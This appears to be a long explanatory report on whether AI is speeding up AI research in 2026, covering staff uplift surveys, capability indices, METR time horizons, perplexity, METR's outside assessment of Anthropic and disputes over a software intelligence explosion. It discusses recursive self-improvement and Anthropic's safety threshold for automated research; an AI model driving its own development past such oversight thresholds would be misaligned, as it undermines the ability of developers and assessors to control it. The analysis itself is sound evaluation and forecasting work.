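METR's main objection was that the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The survey also told staff that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing might have led staff to understate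 what the model could do.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher probability, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

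METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mostly because of evidence other than the survey, including its own tests. It also objected to the survey's question about replacing researchers, which could miss a dramatic speedup in progress if AI ran and analyzed all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

The survey's framing may have led the 16 people to understate what the model could do, but developers in METR's 2025 trial overstated how much AI helped them. Neither problem shows how much to correct the later estimate of four, and Anthropic has published little about how it asked the question behind that estimate.

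The wording could matter as much as the answer. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt distinguishes several things that a "fourfold gain" might mean:

- AI is as useful as having everyone at the company work four times faster, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many staff.
- Without AI, last week's work would have taken four times as long.

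Under Forethought's constants, making everyone four times faster would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.5, while quadrupling the staff would speed it up by a factor of about 1.26. If "four times" instead means that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, the speedup could be even smaller, because that work may include things like METR's example of a data dashboard, which would have taken far longer to build without AI but isn't very important to the project.

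OpenAI asked 101 people a more concrete question, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reports. Taken literally, 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, so agents are equivalent to having 1.67 times as many staff. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3 for extra staff, software progress would be about 1.17 times as fast. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even hypothetically, but their answer implies a much smaller effect than Anthropic's fourfold figure seems to.

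### Greenblatt's test of the fourfold figure

Greenblatt took the first meaning, that everyone works four times faster, and used his formula to estimate that research and development would then go about 2.15 times faster and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times faster. That would be close to a doubling, which is Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

He did not believe it. His best guess in April 2026 was 1.55, which implies an overall acceleration of only about 1.18, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure nearer 1.5 than 4. He said that if he turned out to be wrong, his median estimate of the time until AI can fully automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3, and his estimate for AI matching people at AI research would fall from five years to 2.5. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable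 than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterward.

Greenblatt expects that some people at Anthropic would revise their views if uplift proved much lower than they believe, and that people more skeptical than he is would also respond to credible measurements. Uplift is therefore one of the few quantities that could change the views of several groups in this dispute. However, it would mainly change their views about how soon AI can automate research, not about whether limited compute would then stop the feedback loop.

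Anthropic's second claim bears more directly on compute. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40 if the observed uplift was 4. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of only 5.3 would double progress, and an uplift of 40 would make it more than five times faster.

Taken literally, Anthropic's claim would support the skeptics. If an uplift of 40 no more than doubles overall progress, labor must be a poor substitute for compute. In the CES formula with equal weights, ρ would have to be about −0.5 to −0.7, depending on how much of AI progress comes from software. That would limit software progress to three or four times its present pace, however many automated researchers a company had. Greenblatt suggests a simpler explanation, that the survey responses mostly reflected a general impression and the "4" does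 not measure any exact kind of uplift. In that case, neither the 4 nor the 40 would help much in predicting what full automation would do.

### Heavy use and research output

Both sides should expect AI use to grow faster than research output. If each of the 5.7 agent-workdays at OpenAI were worth a human workday, adding the researcher's own day would give 6.7 times as much labor. With Forethought's exponent for extra staff, software progress would then be only 1.8 times as fast. If an agent-workday were worth a fifth of a human one, progress would be about 1.26 times as fast.

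Skeptics see the gap between use and output as a sign that researchers are short of something else. A reader replied to Kwa on LessWrong that AI let them test more product ideas at lower cost, but they found good ones about as often as before. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and compute may become a tighter limit. In August, OpenAI restricted where one family of models could run, and its researchers soon used much of the freed compute on other models, which suggests they were not short of experiments to run.

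Skeptics can also point out that a researcher who doesn't pay for agents has little reason to use them sparingly. Agent use that costs $2,400 a day at list prices comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days. Some of that use may be for work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Proponents see the same spending as evidence of value, because OpenAI could sell that computing power to customers but instead lets its researchers use more of it every month. They can also argue that results take time to appear, because researchers have to turn an idea into an experiment, test it at larger scales and combine it with other changes before it reaches a released model. It was only in June that agents at OpenAI began to run for longer than people worked, so much of their contribution may not have reached a model yet.

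Some measures of output have risen. OpenAI's November report includes an internal capability index. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found faster progress at Anthropic. But OpenAI had more compute over the same period, and its published records do not show how much progress it would have made with the agents alone.

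The argument from delay is at least testable. If agents are already producing valuable research that has not yet reached a model, models released in 2027 should improve faster than growth in compute can explain. If they don't, and agents are still running several hours for every hour that people work, proponents will need another explanation for the gap.

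## Jumps in the capability of frontier models

To tell whether new models are improving faster, researchers need to measure how much each one improves on the last, but no single benchmark can measure this for long. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The scores therefore flattened because they were approaching that limit, regardless of how fast AI was improving.

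### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counted 37 of them in the spring of 2026. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who sat different exams. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

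score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply that benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch starts with only the benchmark scores and finds the capabilities and difficulties that fit them best. It then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these numbers do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

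Equal steps on the scale need not be equally useful either. Suppose four models are spaced one unit of C apart, and the weakest scores 50% on a benchmark with α = 1. The others score 73%, 88% and 95%. If a researcher needs ten such questions answered correctly in a row, the four models succeed 0.1%, 4%, 28% and 62% of the time. The researcher would hardly notice the first step, which adds about 4 percentage points, but the third adds more than 30.

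Lewis thinks the size of the steps depends partly on Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. People who design benchmarks also choose questions that distinguish between current models, so the measure changes as the models do. If new benchmarks cover a narrower range of ability than old ones, for example, a real slowdown could look like steady progress.

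This matters because "accelerating" means covering more distance each year, and measuring distance requires units of equal size. One way to interpret the units is to use Cunningham and colleagues' conversion rate, under which one point corresponds to software that is about 15% more efficient. Fourteen points would then correspond to a sevenfold gain in efficiency. By this measure, a straight line on the ECI is already exponential growth, and a software intelligence explosion would have to make the line curve upward.

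### How METR estimates time horizons

Time horizons have more familiar units. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines a task's length as the typical time their successful attempts take. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

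A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long the AI works. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The task times come from professionals who are new to each task, so someone who works on a similar project every day might finish much sooner.

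To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By Todd's figures, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, so its curve is very shallow. If a newer model's curve had the same slope, solving 60% of 16-hour tasks would imply a 50% horizon of about 35 hours, while solving 70% would imply about 80 hours. With ten tasks of that length, solving one more could therefore more than double the estimate.

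METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After it enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the midpoint of 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Some of the apparent speedup may be noise. Readers noticed that at 80% reliability, Opus 4.6 lay on a straight line through the earlier models o3 and GPT-5.2, with no sign of a recent speedup.

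METR updated its results on November 20, 2026, with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities, in its full title, as "getting harder to measure." Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

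### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a speedup in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another was two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A flexible curve almost always fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch compared how well the curves predicted data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated both steps.

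Epoch found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep bending upward did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate.

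WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

Skeptics can accept all of this. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the speedup to April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 on METR's time horizons, well before agents did much of the research at any AI company. A new way of training models is enough to explain the speedup, and progress at a faster but constant rate is not a self-sustaining acceleration. The agreement among the three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.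 Lewis suggests that a shared flaw could even account for the speedup in both the ECI and time horizons.

### The frontier by late 2026

Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The table compares some of the record scores with a line that starts at o1-mini and rises at the faster rate.

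| Model | Release | ECI | Line rising 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 140 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 145 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167 |

Epoch's newsletter of November 11 reports the score for Fable 5.2 and the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was therefore about seven points above the line, or six months ahead of it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later, so the gain was not confined to one company. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* reports that Epoch's estimate of the trend had risen to 16.6 points a year by the end of November.

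A seven-point margin is not huge, because Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, and scores can shift when Epoch refits the index or changes its method. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes one such change in method.

Todd also looked at revenue, which has real units and is harder to game than a benchmark. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases.

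### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic's models had been rising along a fairly straight line on this index, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. Todd describes the jump as about six months of progress in two months.

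The size of the implied acceleration depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change came with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it came with Opus 4.6. Both estimates use the same data, which include too few models after the break to determine the slope.

The benchmarks may have exaggerated the change. People who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale put Mythos Preview at about 161, close to the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to agents that write code, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the high end. Anthropic had also been behind other companies on the ECI, so it may have just caught up. In that case, the frontier across all companies should have stayed on its previous trend, but it apparently had not by November.

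Mythos Preview may also have been an unusually large model. It cost about five times as much to use, from which Todd infers that it was probably about five times the size. If so, the index should jump once and then continue at its old slope, because a big increase in training compute brings forward later progress and a company can't repeat it every few months. Opus 4.7, which followed within days, seemed to fit this, since it was only about one point above the old line. But Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its researchers had much help from Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence about whether that help mattered.

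A new training method could produce both a jump in capability and faster progress afterward, as reasoning did in 2024. Progress should stay fast while developers can easily scale up the method, and slow when they can't. *METR Time Horizons* made this argument about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Progress on the ECI did not slow in 2026.

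Todd considers a more lasting version of the idea, in which models learn general skills of planning and correcting errors. A model that can handle tasks that take weeks might then soon handle tasks that take months. One reader objected that a junior programmer who can finish a multiweek task is still not ready to run a project that takes years.

The last possibility is that AI was already speeding up the research, but this looks unlikely for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it did not publish the details. Todd and Greenblatt also both estimate the overall speedup from AI help at a factor of about 1.2, well below the factor of three needed to make six months of progress in two.

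Later models are a better test, because researchers built them with Mythos Preview or its successors available.

| Explanation of the jump | What should follow | The record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark effects or catching up | No lasting change in the frontier across companies | Looks wrong as a full explanation |
| A larger model | One step, then the old slope | Fits only if models kept growing unusually fast |
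| A new training method | A steeper slope that later flattens | Fits so far |
| AI-assisted research | A slope that steepens again with later generations, even if compute grows no faster | Fits so far, but not proven |

A one-time jump in capability takes time to distinguish from a faster rate of progress. Suppose an index has been rising 15 points a year. A single jump of 6 points and a doubling of the rate lead to the same score after about five months. The doubled rate is ahead by about 3 points after seven months, which is roughly the margin of error on one score, and by 9 points after a year.

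Fable 5.2 came out seven months after Mythos Preview and scored 174, up from about 161. That is a gain of 22 points a year, well above the earlier rate of 14. This estimate is rough because it compares a converted score with a measured one, but an analysis of Anthropic's own index gave a similar answer. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. According to dprkay's reading of METR's assessment of Anthropic, a jump alone does not fit.

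The steeper slope still has two or three possible causes. The internal ECI series that OpenAI published in November can't separate them, because it also rises when the company buys more compute. Separating them would require measuring software efficiency at a fixed amount of compute.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A capability index combines the effects of everything a developer does to a model, whereas perplexity covers only pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. A pretrained model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. If p is always 1/8, the loss is 2.08 and the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better prediction lowers both numbers.

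In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's perplexity measurements in November and proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning. Perplexity then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and again in the next internal model.

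At least part of OpenAI's 2026 speedup came from pretraining, as one would expect from larger models or better pretraining methods. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact, because OpenAI measured perplexity on code and recent models train on more code. Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web text and a mixture of other data, and found that the choice of test data made little difference. However, OpenAI's test set was small.

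Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary, the drawbacks are that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can change the number by adjusting how they train the model or format the test, and that a cap on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

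Kaplan's examples make the first of these hard to dispute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The gap is wider among OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models, but o3 scored 12 points higher than it did. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

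Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress perplexity misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the whole open-weight frontier. About half of the frontier's progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining. This share may be different for the leading companies' models.

For the dispute over a software intelligence explosion, perplexity is more useful for identifying the source of a capability gain than for measuring capability. A jump in the ECI with no change in perplexity suggests that the gain came from post-training, while a large fall in perplexity alongside the jump suggests pretraining. Neither pattern shows whether people or AI made the improvement, and a company can lower perplexity just by using more compute for training.

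### How proponents and skeptics read 2026

Proponents see the second speedup in three years as the start of the acceleration they expect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic matched what already seemed to be happening. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Three weeks later, he took OpenAI's perplexity figures as further evidence that progress was accelerating.

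Naam (2026) thinks the charts themselves are misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. On September 1, the extrapolation gave a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam's estimates from company data were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. When he matched the models being compared, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

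Part of the contrast comes from the choice of an 80% success threshold. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest loss of reliability greatly shortens the 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, which puts their 50% horizon at roughly two hours, ten times Naam's 80% figure. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation beyond the range in which METR trusted its original tasks. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum.

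Naam's finding about growth matters more than the size of the gap, because AI could be far less useful on real projects than on benchmarks and still be improving at an accelerating rate. But if its usefulness in research is growing slowly while the ECI rises quickly, the index is a poor guide to the feedback loop. OpenAI's records can't yet settle whether this is happening, because researchers may have been delegating harder tasks as the agents improved.

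Another year of scores will at least show whether progress is still accelerating. If frontier scores go back to rising 14 points a year, the best model in November 2027 should score about 188. At the pace between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, it would score about 196. A score well above 200 would mean that progress had sped up again, and proponents would then have to show that this was not simply because the companies had bought computing power faster.

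## An outside assessment of Anthropic's acceleration

Public scores show that frontier models are improving faster, but not why. Finding the cause requires knowing how unreleased models perform, how much compute each part of training uses, and what the researchers think is holding them back. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine much of this information. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. But Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence behind these conclusions.

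### METR's access

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Their combined effort equaled that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model.

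METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this conflict and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't share it.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR broader access than METR had expected, but could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

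METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not have settled the dispute, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

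### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main conclusion is about well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. It judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at such tasks at roughly double their pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but it left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

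The judgment rests partly on redacted evidence. The main public evidence is METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives several different answers:

| Estimate | Speedup since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
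| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The 95% interval accounts only for error in each model's score, not for METR's choice of models or its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. For example, if the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than METR assumed, a model that solves more of them has improved by less than its score suggests. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on this assumption, and that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the index alone can't rule out a speedup of only 10%.

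Data on unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. Because these models had no public release date, METR dated each one from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could still support the argument that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

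The estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models is harder to explain. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how fast it was improving, which would make the later speedup look too large. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own scores could be the better guide to real progress. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's historical rate of improvement may have been unusually slow. A company that speeds up after a slow period may be catching up, in which case its acceleration would be weak evidence of how fast AI as a whole can improve.

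The estimate could be off for other reasons. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly everything in them, so new models have less room to show improvement. METR is also unsure how closely progress on well-specified tasks tracks progress on the open-ended work people do in most jobs, including much of AI research.

### How much of the speedup METR attributes to AI

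METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and the speedups from different causes multiply, an 80% share would mean that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8) and everything else by a factor of about 1.15 (2^0.2).

METR reached this conclusion partly by elimination. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed. Anthropic redacted the evidence that would show how METR weighed the remaining explanations, so outsiders can't reconstruct how METR got from ruling out training compute to its 80% figure for AI.

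The interviews give some idea of how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take up to two days, so nobody bothered with some experiments. With AI, people now test many more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. The median estimate in a March poll about Mythos Preview had been about four times. METR treated the new polls as very loose evidence.

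The acceleration METR describes comes mostly from people working with AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. However, researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress from accelerating further. It found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This finding bears directly on the skeptics' main objection, that researchers will run short of compute, but Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic can also keep buying chips, and a compute shortage could appear quickly if its supply of hardware stopped growing.

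### Tadepalli's reply

Even if the compute for training a company's released models grew no faster than before, hardware could still have sped up its software progress, because the company could have bought far more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this probably happened at Anthropic, and that it reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

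Tadepalli starts with the formula that Greenblatt used in Redwood Research's essay on the fourfold productivity claim:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Here "R&D compute" means the compute used to test ideas. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers five times as productive. With no extra compute, software progress speeds up by a factor of 5^0.55, or 2.42. But the researchers now have five times as many ideas to test, so each additional chip is more useful. In this formula, the value of an additional chip depends only on the ratio of labor to compute. If chip prices stay the same, it pays to add chips until that ratio returns to its old level, which takes five times as much compute.

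The extra compute multiplies progress by a further 5^0.45, or 2.06, so progress becomes 2.42 × 2.06, or 5, times as fast. Because the two effects multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit by exponent, giving 55% to AI and 45% to compute. This split would be the same for any uplift. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives the result of applying it to METR's 80%:

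- AI gets 0.55 × 80%, or 44% of the acceleration.
- R&D compute gets 0.45 × 80%, or 36%.
- The remaining 20% goes to other causes, as in METR's estimate.

None of these inputs was measured at Anthropic. The 80% is METR's guess, the exponents are Greenblatt's, and the fivefold increase in compute is what a sensible company would choose under the formula. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, gives figures for the company's total compute spending, but that total also includes the cost of serving customers. Tadepalli's argument depends on R&D compute having grown faster than before, since growth at the old rate would already have contributed to the old rate of progress.

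Tadepalli has some indirect evidence for this account. One researcher in METR's interviews described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute," and no longer on code. Another said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Tadepalli also notes that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but did not rule out R&D compute. METR said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which also fits this account if Anthropic can avoid a bottleneck by adding compute.

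The weakest assumption, as Tadepalli acknowledges, is that each additional unit of compute costs the same. Anthropic has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them away from training and paying customers, so the cost probably rises. The table shows how a rising cost changes the result when AI raises the researchers' productivity fivefold and the other assumptions stay the same.

| Rise in the cost of additional compute, each time R&D compute doubles | Growth in R&D compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
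|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 44% |
| 15% | 3.2-fold | 50% |
| 50% | 2.2-fold | 57% |
| 100% | 1.8-fold | 62% |
| 150% | 1.6-fold | 64% |

A rise of only 15% per doubling is enough to bring AI's share back to half, so the conclusion that it is less than half is fragile. We can be much more confident that R&D compute contributed, because AI's share returns to METR's 80% only if R&D compute grew no faster than its old trend.

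Tadepalli considers several reasons AI's share might be high and rejects them. Anthropic might have been slow to move compute to research, but AI would get even 80% of the joint credit (64% of the whole acceleration) only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if AI companies did not reconsider how they divide their compute every month. Labor might also matter much more than the formula assumes, with an exponent of about 0.9, but Tadepalli finds that implausible because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on R&D compute. If labor and compute are poor substitutes, AI's share is lower, because researchers with more ideas need extra compute even more.

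Tadepalli suggests that METR may have included the effect of extra R&D compute in AI's contribution, because the compute became so useful only once AI had made the researchers more productive. That would be reasonable if the question is how fast Anthropic would be moving had AI never helped it. In the fivefold example, Anthropic would have bought no extra compute without AI, and progress would have stayed at its old pace.

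A software intelligence explosion, however, has to work with fixed hardware, so only the factor of 2.42 counts, not the further 2.06. If overall progress doubled, Tadepalli's 44% means that AI would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.36 without the extra compute, compared with about 1.7 under METR's 80%. Tadepalli also concludes that if much of the acceleration depends on R&D compute, limiting that compute would slow AI progress more than METR's figure suggests. The AI Futures Project has proposed caps on R&D compute.

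### Anthropic's threshold

How much of the speedup comes from AI also matters for Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the two conditions for reaching it in the version that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI automating research is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

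Anthropic's August risk report covered February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code it merged and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low." A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models had saturated the company's best task-based tests.

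The private version of the risk report was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But in that version Anthropic also called it plausible that the company had passed a factor of two overall. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

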